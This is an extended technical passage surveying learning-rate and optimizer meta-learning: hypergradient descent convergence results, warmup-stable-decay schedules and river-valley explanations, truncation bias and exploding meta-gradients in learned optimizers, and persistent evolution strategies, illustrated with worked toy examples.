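For a long time hypergradient descent had little theory behind it. Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, give what they describe as its first rigorous convergence analysis, using a framework known as online scaled gradient methods. The framework replaces the learning rate with a matrix $P$, so that a step is $w_{k+1} = w_k - P_k g_k$. A multiple of the identity gives an ordinary learning rate, a diagonal matrix gives one rate per weight, and a full matrix can act as any preconditioner. After each step, the method scores $P_k$ by the reduction in loss relative to the squared gradient,

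$$r_k = \frac{\ell(w_k) - \ell(w_{k+1})}{\lVert g_k \rVert^2},$$

and adjusts $P$ by gradient ascent on this score. The information is as short-sighted as in Baydin and colleagues' rule.

These one-step scores give a long-run guarantee if the loss is convex, with curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $L$ everywhere. The squared gradient is then at least $2\mu$ times the excess loss, so a step with a nonnegative score $r_k$ multiplies the excess loss by at most $1 - 2\mu r_k$. Over $K$ such steps with average score $\bar r$, the excess loss is multiplied by at most $(1 - 2\mu \bar r)^K$, so a high average score is enough for fast convergence. Standard results on online learning show that the average score is at most a term of order $1/\sqrt K$ below what the best fixed $P$ would have scored at the same weights. A plain learning rate of $1/L$ scores at least $1/(2L)$, so the method eventually converges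 at least as fast as this classical choice guarantees, and faster if a better $P$ exists.

The unmodified rule can take a long time to find a good $P$. On a simple quadratic, the loss rose to about $10^{30}$ before the rule found one and converged quickly. Chu and colleagues prevent this rise by skipping any weight update that would increase the loss, while still updating $P$.

These theorems allow very unequal curvature but assume exact gradients, whereas the bias on the quadratic also requires noise. With persistent noise the argument fails because one-step reductions in loss no longer measure progress, as the two-direction example showed. The theorems also compare the method with a fixed $P$, not with the best schedule, so they don't guarantee optimality and are consistent with the noiseless example in which greedy rates were short-sighted. Learning a full matrix can also avoid the bias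 by evening out the curvature, but storing one for a large network is impractical.

Zhang and colleagues extend the framework to noisy gradients. They compute the step on one batch and score it on another to avoid the failure in their example. Their guarantee for stochastic gradient descent requires the noise to shrink in proportion to the true gradient, so that it vanishes at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. The noisy quadratic violates this condition because its noise is as large at the minimum as elsewhere.

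Shrinking noise alone isn't enough, as Collins-Woodfin and colleagues' regression problem showed. Zhang and colleagues also need large batches to make the noise small relative to the gradient. If the method uses the score above and must also estimate the loss from batches, the required batch size grows with the square of the ratio $L/\mu$, up to logarithmic factors. A ratio of 100 requires a batch size on the order of 10,000, and a ratio of 10,000 requires one on the order of 100 million. The theory therefore requires the largest batches on the problems where short-horizon bias is worst.

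Zhang and colleagues' other guarantee is for a method with variance reduction, which periodically computes the gradient on the entire dataset and uses it to correct the noisy gradients in between. The method adjusts $P$ only when it computes this full gradient, so the adjustment uses exact information. They leave open whether their analysis of stochastic gradient descent can cover noise that doesn't vanish, the case Wu and colleagues studied.

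In experiments, the version that scores each step on its own batch worked better than the version with a guarantee, which tended to set conservative rates. This may be because reusing the batch pushes the rate up and looking only one step ahead pushes it down, so the two errors partly cancel. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, the reused-batch version clearly outperformed stochastic gradient descent and Adam, but both baselines ran at a rate of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues didn't tune for the task. These results don't show how the method would compare with a tuned schedule that decays late.

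### Why late decay lowers the loss so sharply

Late decay has become common in language-model training. The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate over a short initial phase, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. The loss stays above that of a conventional schedule for most of the run, then drops steeply in the decay phase and often ends lower.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the loss as a valley with a river at the bottom. The loss changes steeply across the valley and falls gently along the river. A high learning rate makes the weights bounce between the slopes, which raises the loss, but it also moves them quickly downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle near the river, and the loss then drops to reflect the earlier progress. The steep and flat directions correspond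 to those of the noisy quadratic, except that the river can keep descending and, in the general picture, bend.

For a straight river with noise only across it, Wen and colleagues prove that the expected loss is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx R\Big(\sum_{k \le t} \alpha_k\Big) + c\,\alpha_t ,$$

where $R$ is the loss along the river and $c$ depends on the noise and the number of steep directions. Progress along the river depends on the sum of all learning rates so far, and the extra loss from bouncing depends only on the current one. They conjecture that similar results hold for curved rivers.

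They looked for the valley in a language model with 124 million parameters. One run kept the learning rate constant up to 25 billion tokens, and another branched off at 20 billion and decayed the rate over the remaining 5 billion. For each run, they measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With a constant rate, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between two points on opposite slopes of a valley. With decay, it fell smoothly along the whole line. This supports the valley picture but doesn't establish it, because a line covers very little of a space with 124 million dimensions.

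Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley arises because some text is more predictable than other text. In a toy language that assigns names to the residents of cities, they show that cities where nearly everyone has the same name produce flat directions, while cities with many different names produce steep ones. The model mainly learned the predictable names while the learning rate was constant, then improved its estimates for the uncertain ones as the rate decayed.

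Suppose the river descends steadily, by $s$ per unit of learning rate, and the bouncing adjusts at once. By the formula, holding a rate $\alpha$ for $H$ steps then changes the loss at the end of the window by $(c - sH)\,\alpha$, apart from a constant. A tuner that measures only current loss will therefore choose the lowest available rate if $H$ is less than $c/s$ and the highest if $H$ is greater. With $c/s = 1{,}000$, a tuner with a 5-step window would cut the rate at the first opportunity, as in Wu and colleagues' online experiment. Rivers also tend to flatten during training, which lowers $s$ and raises $c/s$, so a window that was long enough early in a run can become too short later.

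A sudden improvement is therefore poor evidence for a lower rate, because lowering the rate reduces the bouncing term only once but slows movement along the river at every remaining step. The remedy from the two-direction example, decaying each candidate to the same low rate before scoring it, would work here too. Warmup-stable-decay training already branches off short decay phases to obtain finished models at several points in a run. These phases take considerable compute, though, since Wen and colleagues used decay phases of about 10 per cent of the run, and a tuner would have to run one for every rate it compared.

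### Schedules from fitted curves and from theory

A tuner can avoid much of this cost by predicting the final loss. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, fit a formula with seven parameters to the loss curves of at most three training runs. It has the form

$$\text{loss}(t) = L_0 + A\,S(t)^{-a} - D(t),$$

where $S(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates so far and $D(t)$ is the further reduction due to decay. To a first approximation, $D(t)$ is proportional to how far the rate has dropped from its peak, although after an abrupt cut the benefit takes some steps to appear. This is close to the river-valley formula, but it comes from measured curves. Luo and colleagues also show that a law of this form arises on quadratic losses when curvature and noise follow certain power laws.

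Once the formula is available, the outer loop needs no training runs, so it can minimize the predicted loss at the end of a full run. Luo and colleagues considered only schedules in which the rate never rises after warmup. The best one held the rate high and then decayed it, much like warmup-stable-decay. On a model with 400 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, it beat tuned versions of warmup-stable-decay and the standard cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve.

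Theory supports ending at a low rate but is less settled on when the decay should start. Schaipp and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, find that a bound from convex optimization matches the behavior of schedules in large-model training. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) points out that, for a constant rate followed by linear decay, this bound has no logarithmic penalty in the number of steps, unlike many older bounds. The bound is smallest with linear decay over the entire run if the peak rate is fully tuned, but a shorter decay phase can be best if the peak rate is fixed. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) proves a corresponding result for least-squares regression, where decay over the whole run is the best warmup-stable-decay schedule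 once the peak rate is optimal.

When their peak rates are tuned, the two kinds of schedule can have nearly equal sums of learning rates, and in both formulas above this sum determines how far training has progressed. The least-squares paper cites measurements by Schaipp and colleagues on language models, in which the best peak rate for linear decay over the whole run was about twice the best one for decay over the last 20 per cent. The learning rate averages half its peak in the first schedule and 90 per cent of its peak in the second, so doubling the first schedule's peak makes the sums nearly equal.

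*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) finds a different optimal schedule for problems on which the loss falls slowly with training. This schedule holds the learning rate at its highest stable value, then decays it over a fraction of the run that shrinks as the run gets longer. The cap on the rate probably explains the difference, because when stability rules out a higher peak, the only way to increase the sum of the rates is to stay at the peak for longer.

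Choosing the warmup length is a related problem, because a longer warmup can reduce early performance but improve it later. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) uses a model fitted to three shorter runs to select the warmup length for runs of 128,000 steps. Extending the shorter runs from 20,000 toward 64,000 steps did not steadily improve the selection. The error changed most while these runs were still short, then stayed in a similar range.

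## Biased short unrolls and unstable long ones in a neural-network optimizer

Wu and colleagues gave the outer loop unbiased meta-gradients of an objective that covered too few steps. Metz and colleagues studied the reverse case, where the objective covers the whole run but the meta-gradients come from segments of it. Meta-gradients from short segments pointed the wrong way, and those from long segments were too erratic to follow. Most of their paper is about training a small neural network as an optimizer despite both problems.

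### Adam's learning rate in short segments

To measure the bias, they tuned only Adam's learning rate, for a small two-layer network that classifies MNIST digits. Every inner run lasted 10,000 steps, and the meta-objective was the average loss over the run. The outer loop started from a rate of 0.001, close to the best value. The experiments differed only in segment length. The longest segment covered the entire run, so that experiment had no truncation.

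With segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the outer loop raised the learning rate and the meta-objective fell. With much shorter segments, it lowered the learning rate, moving it away from the best value and making the meta-objective worse. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient.

Metz and colleagues also plotted the meta-gradient segment by segment. It was strongly negative at the start of the run, which favors a higher learning rate, and slightly positive later, which favors a lower one. The two-direction quadratic from the second section reproduces this pattern. With a constant learning rate of 0.002, a run of 200 steps scored on its summed excess loss, and segments of 10 steps, the first segment contributes about −320 to the truncated meta-gradient and each of the other 19 contributes between 200 and 230. The truncated meta-gradient therefore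 totals about +3,800, while the true meta-gradient is about −6,400, so the outer loop would lower the learning rate when it should raise it.

The two totals differ because truncation removes more of the benefit of a higher rate than of the harm. A higher rate moves the weights further along the flat direction, which lowers every later loss, but truncation counts only those in the same segment. A higher rate also adds noise in the steep direction, which shows up within a few steps, mostly before the segment ends. In the example, truncation keeps 82 per cent of the steep direction's contribution, which is positive, and only 6 per cent of the flat direction's, which is negative. The result resembles short-horizon bias even though the objective covers all 200 steps.

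The bias remained when Metz and colleagues changed the outer optimizer. They had used Adam there too, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the few large negative meta-gradients could have counted for less than the many small positive ones. But they found a similar bias with other settings of Adam and with plain gradient descent.

They also point out that truncated meta-gradients need not be the gradient of any function. This can't happen with a single learning rate, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of another function. The outer loop in this experiment was in effect minimizing a different objective, one that favors low learning rates. A learned optimizer has many meta-parameters, so its outer loop may not be minimizing any function.

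### When truncation does little harm

Truncation works well in some other applications. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, derived conditions under which it should. They considered a run of $T$ steps scored at its end, with backpropagation through only the last $K$. If every curvature of the inner loss is at least $\mu > 0$ and the learning rate $\alpha$ is at most one over the highest curvature, the bias satisfies

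$$\text{bias} \le C\,\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu},$$

where $C$ depends on the final gradient and on how strongly the meta-parameters affect a single step. The bound falls exponentially with $K$ because every further step of descent shrinks whatever displacement an earlier step caused. How fast it falls depends on the spread of curvatures. At the highest allowed rate, reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 460 more steps if the highest curvature is 100 times the lowest, and about 46,000 if it is 10,000 times the lowest.

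The result is most useful for meta-parameters that change where the inner run ends up. Shaban and colleagues gave each of 5,000 MNIST training images its own weight in the loss. Half the labels were wrong, and the outer loop tuned the weights so that a linear classifier would do well on clean data. Backpropagating through all 100 inner steps gave a test accuracy of 88.3 per cent, compared with 88.1 per cent for the last five steps and 87.5 per cent for the last step alone. The truncated outer loop settled at a point where the true meta-gradient was not zero, but this reduced test accuracy only slightly.

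For a learning rate, the bound can be small even when truncation loses much of the meta-gradient. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, backpropagating through half the run recovers exactly half of the meta-gradient, however long the run is. The absolute bias becomes tiny in longer runs only because the whole meta-gradient shrinks too.

Shaban and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that even one-step backpropagation can lead the outer loop to a point where the true meta-gradient is zero. This result requires at least as many meta-parameters as weights, so it does not apply to tuning a single learning rate, and it does not allow random batches. They show by counterexample that convergence can fail when the outer objective depends on the meta-parameters directly as well as through the inner run.

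Another of their experiments directly compares truncation with a short horizon. The task was to learn new handwritten characters from one example each, and the outer loop tuned the starting point, the regularization and the inner learning rate. After 15,000 outer updates, accuracy was 97.7 per cent with 50-step runs that backpropagated through only the last step, and 96.6 per cent with single-step runs. The backward pass covered one step in both cases, so the drop came from the shorter run. The drop was only about one percentage point, on a task where short runs are normal.

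Leaving early steps out of differentiation can even improve a meta-gradient. When the inner run serves only to reach a solution, the derivative of the current weights can at first move away from the derivative of the solution, even as the weights approach the solution. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) shows that excluding the early iterations from differentiation reduces this effect. Starting each inner run from an earlier solution has a similar benefit without explicit truncation. These methods help little in tuning an optimizer, because the early steps are part of what the outer loop has to improve.

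### Exploding meta-gradients

Longer segments reduce the bias but bring back the instability that truncation was meant to avoid. In the formula from the first section, each step multiplies the learning rate's earlier effects by $I - \alpha H_j$, which is $1 - \alpha h$ in a direction with curvature $h$. Its magnitude exceeds 1 if the curvature is negative or greater than $2/\alpha$. If the magnitude is 1.1 at every step, the effect grows by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 steps and about $10^{41}$ over 1,000. Magnitudes above 1 are likely in deep networks because the largest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\alpha$ during training.

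Meta-gradients can explode even on a quadratic without noise. In *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied plain gradient descent scored on its final loss and proved that this meta-objective is convex in the learning rate and has a single minimum. However, its derivative is exponentially small for rates at which the inner run converges and exponentially large for rates well into the range where it diverges, so no fixed outer step size suits both. For $\ell(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$ with $w_0 = 1$ and a run of 100 steps, the derivative is about $-8 \times 10^{-8}$ at a rate of 0.1 and about $10^{37}$ at a rate of 2.5.

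Wang and colleagues fix this by scoring the logarithm of the final loss, divided by the number of steps. In the same example, the two derivatives become −2.2 and 1.3, and they prove that the outer loop then converges to the best rate. But ordinary backpropagation can still fail, because it computes the new derivative as a ratio of two numbers that are both exponentially large or small. At a rate of 2.5, the loss exceeds the range of standard 32-bit arithmetic after about 110 steps. Standard software returned invalid values in many of their tests. When they factored out a common term from both numbers before computing them, an outer loop on 80-step runs converged within 300 updates.

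On this quadratic, the exploding meta-gradient at least has the right sign, so the problem is one of scale. If the inner loss has several minima, the meta-gradient can also stop giving useful directions. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

$$\ell(w) = (w-4)(w-3)\,w^2 ,$$

which has a minimum of 0 at $w = 0$ and a lower one of about −3.1 near $w = 3.6$, with a barrier in between. They started gradient descent at $w = -1.2$ and varied the momentum. With low momentum, the weight settled in the first minimum. With slightly more, it crossed the barrier and reached the lower one. With more still, it swung back and forth before settling in one of the two.

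After a few steps, the loss varies smoothly with the momentum. After many steps, almost every run has settled, so the loss is nearly constant over ranges of momentum and changes abruptly between them. The meta-gradient is huge at the jumps and close to zero everywhere else, even where a slightly different momentum would lead to a better minimum.

A small network trained with Adam showed the same sensitivity. It was trained for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1 per cent, with all sources of randomness fixed. The runs began almost identically but ended with very different weights. These learning rates are about 150 times the good value for MNIST, so the experiment shows how unstable training can become but is weak evidence about well-tuned runs.

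Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, later applied a learned optimizer with the same design to small networks on MNIST, always using the same batch of data. The meta-objective was smooth for short unrolls, but for longer ones it had smooth regions next to jagged ones. The variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly with unroll length at some settings of the optimizer's weights and exponentially at others. The meta-objective looked flat along many randomly chosen directions through the space of meta-parameters, and the paper's illustration shows the most striking of ten candidates.

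*Gradients are Not All You Need* traces exploding gradients to the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the current state affects the next one. For gradient descent, this is $I - \alpha H$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. If its eigenvalues often exceed 1 in magnitude, small differences grow exponentially, as in a chaotic system. An extremely low learning rate avoids this, but such an optimizer would be of little use. The paper also cites evidence that optimization generally moves a system toward instability.

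Such gradients are unreliable in direction as well as size. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, had met this problem when tuning a robot controller by differentiating through simulated movements. Over long simulations, the direction of the gradient became essentially random, and they concluded that averaging over even millions of simulated trajectories would not be enough. Clipping, a common remedy that limits the size of the gradient, doesn't help much for the same reason.

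*Gradients are Not All You Need* shows both errors in training a controller for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to walk in 400-step simulations. Backpropagation through all 400 steps found no useful controller despite an extensive search over settings, and clipping didn't help. Training on short segments typically produced a robot that lunged a short distance forward and stayed on its feet. Only a narrow band of intermediate lengths produced a walking gait. A standard reinforcement-learning method that doesn't differentiate through the simulation easily beat all of these attempts.

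### Smoothing the meta-objective

Metz and colleagues dealt with the jagged meta-objective by averaging it over nearby settings. If $\theta$ stands for all the meta-parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the original meta-objective, the smoothed version is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[L(\theta + \sigma n)\big],$$

where $n$ is a vector of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The variance $\sigma^2$ was 0.01 in all their experiments. An abrupt jump in $L$ becomes a gradual slope in $\mathcal{L}$. This changes the objective slightly, since an optimizer now scores well only if small random changes to its weights leave it working well.

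There are two unbiased ways to estimate the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$. One is to draw a random $n$ and backpropagate through the run at $\theta + \sigma n$. The other, evolution strategies (ES), needs no backpropagation. It runs the optimizer at two opposite perturbations and computes

$$g_{\text{ES}} = \frac{L(\theta + \sigma n) - L(\theta - \sigma n)}{2\sigma}\, n .$$

If the first perturbation gives the higher loss, the estimated gradient points along $n$; otherwise it points the opposite way. Both methods give the same answer when averaged over many draws, but their variances can differ greatly.

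Suppose there is one meta-parameter, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and $\theta$ lies in the middle of a cliff where $L$ rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of one millionth. The slope of the smoothed objective is about 4. Backpropagation returns a slope of one million for the roughly four samples in a million that land on the cliff and zero for all the others. These slopes average to the correct value, but a single sample has a standard deviation of about 2,000. With ES, the two perturbed values almost always lie on opposite sides of the cliff, so $L$ differs by 1 between them, and the estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of about 3.

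On a smooth slope with 1,000 meta-parameters, the comparison reverses because a single backward pass gives the whole gradient, while each ES pair measures the slope along only one random direction. ES needs around 1,000 pairs to reduce the typical error of its estimate to the size of the gradient.

Metz and colleagues therefore computed both estimates and weighted each by the inverse of its variance:

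$$g = \frac{g_{\text{BP}}/v_{\text{BP}} + g_{\text{ES}}/v_{\text{ES}}}{1/v_{\text{BP}} + 1/v_{\text{ES}}} ,$$

where $g_{\text{BP}}$ is the backpropagated estimate and $v$ stands for variance. If the two estimates are independent and their variances are known, the combined variance is never higher than the lower of the two. The idea came from Parmas and colleagues, who applied it at every step of the backward pass and in some cases reduced the variance by a factor of a million. Metz and colleagues combined the estimates only once, at the end, because this was simpler and worked well.

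During outer training, the variance of the ES estimate stayed about constant, while the variance of the backpropagated estimate began about five orders of magnitude below it and ended about twenty orders of magnitude above it. The combination gives practically no weight to an estimate with so much more variance than the other, so the method relied almost entirely on backpropagation at first and on ES by the end. The unrolls also became longer during outer training, which probably accounts for part of the change.

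The team had to estimate the variances from samples, and they used the same samples for the gradients. They note that this can introduce a bias but found that it worked well. It could fail with the cliff, because usually none of 128 samples would land on it. Every backpropagated slope would then be zero, as would their measured variance, and the formula would put full weight on the wrong gradient estimate. This failure is less likely when the meta-objective is jagged everywhere, because most batches then contain some extreme values.

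Smoothing and ES address only the variance. An ES estimate from a short segment has the same kind of truncation bias as a backpropagated one, because it leaves out the effect the perturbation would have had on earlier segments. The combined estimator reduced this bias by making longer segments usable.

### Training the optimizer on longer and longer unrolls

The learned optimizer was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 weights. It processed each weight of the inner network separately. Its inputs were the current gradient, the weight's value, running averages of past gradients over five time scales, and an encoding of the step number that allowed it to imitate a learning-rate schedule. One output set the direction of the update and the other set its size on a logarithmic scale. The team scaled both outputs down by a factor of 1,000 because otherwise the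 untrained optimizer took far larger steps than any known optimizer and started in a highly chaotic region.

The inner problem was to train an image classifier for 10,000 steps. The classifier had three convolutional layers and about 20,000 weights. Each task used ten classes of small images from ImageNet, and 300 of the 1,000 classes appeared only in testing. The optimizer was therefore specialized for one architecture and meant for use on new data.

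The unroll length followed a curriculum, rising linearly from 50 to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates, with random variation of up to 20 per cent. Early on, short segments took little compute and were accurate enough to improve an optimizer that still performed very poorly. By the end, one segment covered roughly the whole run, so little truncation bias remained.

As baselines, Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each task. They also tuned eight of Adam's settings together, including learning-rate decay and regularization, by trying more than 2,000 combinations across the same distribution of tasks. The learned optimizer, in versions trained on training loss and on validation loss, beat this stronger baseline on most of 100 new tasks. Its training loss approached zero in less computing time than that of the hand-designed methods, even though it ran 177 batches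 per second on a graphics processor, compared with 278 for Adam. Metz and colleagues describe it as the first learned optimizer to perform comparably to existing methods in computing time.

The comparison over 100 tasks used the loss averaged over the first 10,000 steps, which outer training also minimized. It therefore favors fast optimizers and is a weaker measure of final loss. The advantage also depended on the inner network. When the team added batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals, and trained new optimizers for it, four out of five beat Adam with a tuned learning rate, but none beat Adam with all eight settings tuned.

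Further experiments removed one component at a time. With unrolls fixed at 10 or 100 steps, the optimizers converged poorly. All runs used the same total number of inner steps, so shorter unrolls allowed more outer updates, but these didn't make up for the bias. With unrolls fixed at 1,000 steps, results varied widely between random starting points. Combining the backpropagation and ES estimators was more stable and performed better than using either alone. Removing the step number from the inputs made little difference, but the optimizer failed to converge without the running averages of past gradients.

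The curriculum ended with unrolls ten times as long as the fixed-length unrolls that were unreliable, so length alone can't explain the unreliability. Long unrolls are probably most harmful at the start, when an untrained optimizer can behave chaotically, and the short unrolls had probably moved its parameters to a more stable region before the long ones began. The experiments don't test this directly.

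Newer work applies a curriculum to the length of the inner run instead of the length of the segments. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) computes meta-gradients over short segments with persistent evolution strategies (PES), which avoids truncation bias, and increases the horizon in steps as outer training proceeds. Increasing the horizon quickly exposes the optimizer to very long runs sooner but risks instability, and one of the paper's configurations did become unstable.

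According to *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, research on learned optimizers has turned to estimators that don't backpropagate through the run, such as ES and PES. In *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, a July preprint, Yom (2026) argues that, in general, gradients become useless beyond a "predictability horizon" set by how fast small differences grow, so learning over long spans requires random variation and selection. The evidence is a two-parameter toy system in which sampling recovers the correct gradient while backpropagation diverges. The preprint includes no experiments on neural networks.

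## Removing truncation bias with persistent evolution strategies

Metz and colleagues reduced truncation bias by lengthening the segments until one covered roughly the whole run. Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Vicol and colleagues published in 2021, keeps the segments short and removes the bias by using the random perturbations differently. Like plain ES, it uses only the losses, without backpropagating through the run.

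### A run with two segments

Suppose a run has two segments and one meta-parameter $\theta$. Write $\theta_1$ for its value in the first segment and $\theta_2$ for its value in the second. The two values are equal, but separate names show where each effect comes from. Let the losses be

$$L_1 = \theta_1, \qquad L_2 = -3\theta_1 + \theta_2 .$$

Raising $\theta$ in the first segment raises the loss there but lowers the loss in the next segment by three times as much. The total loss is $-2\theta_1 + \theta_2 = -\theta$, so the true gradient is −1 and the outer loop should raise $\theta$. Truncation treats the state at the start of the second segment as a constant, so the $-3\theta_1$ term is left out of the gradient. Each segment then contributes +1, so the estimated gradient is +2 and the outer loop lowers $\theta$.

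Truncated ES makes the same error because every perturbed copy of the run starts the second segment from the same state, so $\theta_1$ never varies.

In PES, each copy keeps its own state. If a copy uses $\theta + \varepsilon_1$ in the first segment and $\theta + \varepsilon_2$ in the second, its losses are $\theta + \varepsilon_1$ and $-3(\theta + \varepsilon_1) + (\theta + \varepsilon_2)$. The perturbations are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. PES multiplies the first loss by $\varepsilon_1$ and the second by $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, then divides both products by $\sigma^2$. The first resulting term averages 1. The second averages −2, because $\varepsilon_1$ contributes −3 and $\varepsilon_2$ contributes 1. Their sum therefore averages −1, which is the true gradient.

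Neither change works without the other. If the copies kept their states but PES multiplied the second loss by $\varepsilon_2$ alone, the effect of $\varepsilon_1$ would average out and the result would be +2 again. If the copies were reset to a common state, $L_2$ would not depend on $\varepsilon_1$, and including $\varepsilon_1$ in the multiplier would only add noise.

### The estimator and the algorithm

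For a run with $M$ segments, let $L_t$ be the loss in segment $t$ and $L$ the sum of these losses. Since every $\theta_t$ equals $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{M} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_\tau} .$$

The derivation treats $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ as separate parameters and applies plain ES to all of them at once. To estimate the derivative with respect to $\theta_\tau$, ES multiplies the total loss by $\varepsilon_\tau$. Adding up these estimates gives

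$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\Bigg(\sum_{\tau=1}^{M} \varepsilon_\tau\Bigg) \sum_{t=1}^{M} L_t\Bigg] .$$

The loss in segment $t$ cannot depend on perturbations from later segments. Those have mean zero, so their products with $L_t$ average to zero and the formula can omit them:

$$g_{\text{PES}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{t=1}^{M} \xi_t L_t\Bigg], \qquad \xi_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \varepsilon_\tau .$$

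Each term is available as soon as its segment ends, so the outer loop can update the meta-parameters before the run ends. The table compares the resulting algorithm with truncated ES for segments of $K$ steps.

| Stage | Truncated ES | PES |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a segment | All copies start from one saved state | Each copy continues from its own state |
| Inner steps | $K$ steps at $\theta$ plus a new perturbation | The same |
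| Multiplier for the segment's loss | The new perturbation | The sum of the copy's perturbations so far |
| Outer update | Average the products over the copies, divide by $\sigma^2$, change $\theta$ | The same |
| Before the next segment | Advance the saved state by $K$ steps without perturbation | Nothing, since each copy keeps its state and sum |
| End of the run | Reset the saved state | Reset all states and sums |

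Both algorithms draw perturbations in opposite pairs, which greatly reduces the variance. PES takes $2K$ inner steps per pair, whereas truncated ES takes $3K$ because it also has to advance the saved state.

### What is unbiased and what is not

PES gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed meta-objective, which is the average loss when each segment has its own random perturbation. If the original meta-objective is quadratic, the estimate is also unbiased for its gradient, because the constant and second-order terms are the same for both perturbations in an opposite pair and cancel, leaving the linear term.

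"Quadratic" here means that the meta-objective is quadratic in $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$, which a quadratic inner loss does not guarantee. For $\ell(w) = \tfrac12 w^2$ and $w_0 = 1$, the loss after two steps with learning rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ is $\tfrac12(1-\alpha_1)^2(1-\alpha_2)^2$, a polynomial of degree four. If both steps share a learning rate of 0.1, the derivative with respect to that rate is −1.458. With one-step segments and $\sigma = 0.1$, the PES estimate averages −1.476. This error comes from smoothing and shrinks with $\sigma$.

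The proof also assumes that the meta-parameters stay fixed during a run, so it leaves out the hysteresis mentioned in the first section. In a run with 500 segments, the final state depends on 500 slightly different settings, and PES treats all of them as the current one. Removing this error completely would require a full run for each update, which would lose the benefit of short segments. Small outer steps keep the error mild but slow outer training.

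### Variance

With one segment, PES is the same as plain ES. On a quadratic meta-objective with $P$ meta-parameters and gradient $g$, the estimate from one pair of opposite perturbations has a total variance of $(P+1)\lVert g \rVert^2$, so the noise grows with the number of meta-parameters even when the run is not divided into segments.

How division into segments changes the variance depends on how the segments' effects are related. Vicol and colleagues worked out several idealized cases. If each segment affects all later losses and these effects are unrelated, the variance grows as $M^2 + PM$, where $M$ is the number of segments and $P$ is the number of optimizer weights. With 1,000 weights, the $PM$ term dominates until there are about 1,000 segments, so doubling the number of segments roughly doubles the variance.

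If all the effects are identical, the paper gives a variance that falls in proportion to $1/M$. This overstates the reduction, because one step in the paper's appendix omits a factor of $P$. With the factor restored, the variance in this case falls by at most a third, however many segments there are.

The team also measured the variance on a tiny recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. They divided a sequence of 10,000 characters into between 1 and 10,000 segments and kept the parameters fixed to exclude hysteresis. As the number of segments increased, the variance first fell and then grew linearly. Real text gave variances between those for random characters and a single repeated character.

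PES estimates are especially noisy when effects oppose each other. In the two-segment example, one pair of opposite, normally distributed perturbations gives an estimate with mean −1 and variance 14. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 1,400 pairs. Truncated ES has a variance of only 4, but its mean is +2 instead of the correct −1.

If the inner run is differentiable, backpropagation can reduce the noise. The variant PES+Analytic backpropagates through only the current segment and uses perturbations to estimate the effects of earlier ones. On the character-prediction task, this lowered the variance by one to two orders of magnitude with the same number of copies. PES+Analytic requires an additional unperturbed run and can't use scores such as accuracy, which have no useful gradient. It can also increase the variance. In the two-segment example, the variance rises from 14 to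 18 because the noise in the two segments' estimates had partly canceled.

### Tests on toy problems

Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier designed a task called influence balancing, in which gradients computed over short segments have the wrong sign. The state is a list of 23 numbers. At each step, each number becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbor, except the last, which is halved. The system then adds $\theta$ to the first 10 numbers and subtracts it from the other 13. The loss is half the squared distance between the first number and 1.

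For the first ten steps, a higher $\theta$ can only raise the first number, because the subtractions take longer to reach it. In the long run the subtractions outweigh the additions, and the first number settles at $-6\theta$. The outer loop started at $\theta = 0.5$, where this value is −3, and should have lowered $\theta$ to $-1/6$, where it is 1. Gradients from short segments point toward a higher $\theta$ instead, which moves the value further from 1.

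Truncated backpropagation with segments of 1 or 10 steps did not converge. PES, with 1,000 copies and $\sigma = 0.1$, almost exactly matched real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which computes exact gradients by carrying the derivative of the state forward. Wu and colleagues did this for two settings, but for a learned optimizer with 1,000 weights and a network with 400,000, RTRL would have to store 400 million derivatives. Unbiased online recurrent optimization (UORO) approximates RTRL with less memory by replacing these derivatives with a random rank-one estimate. UORO reached the same performance after about 30,000 iterations.

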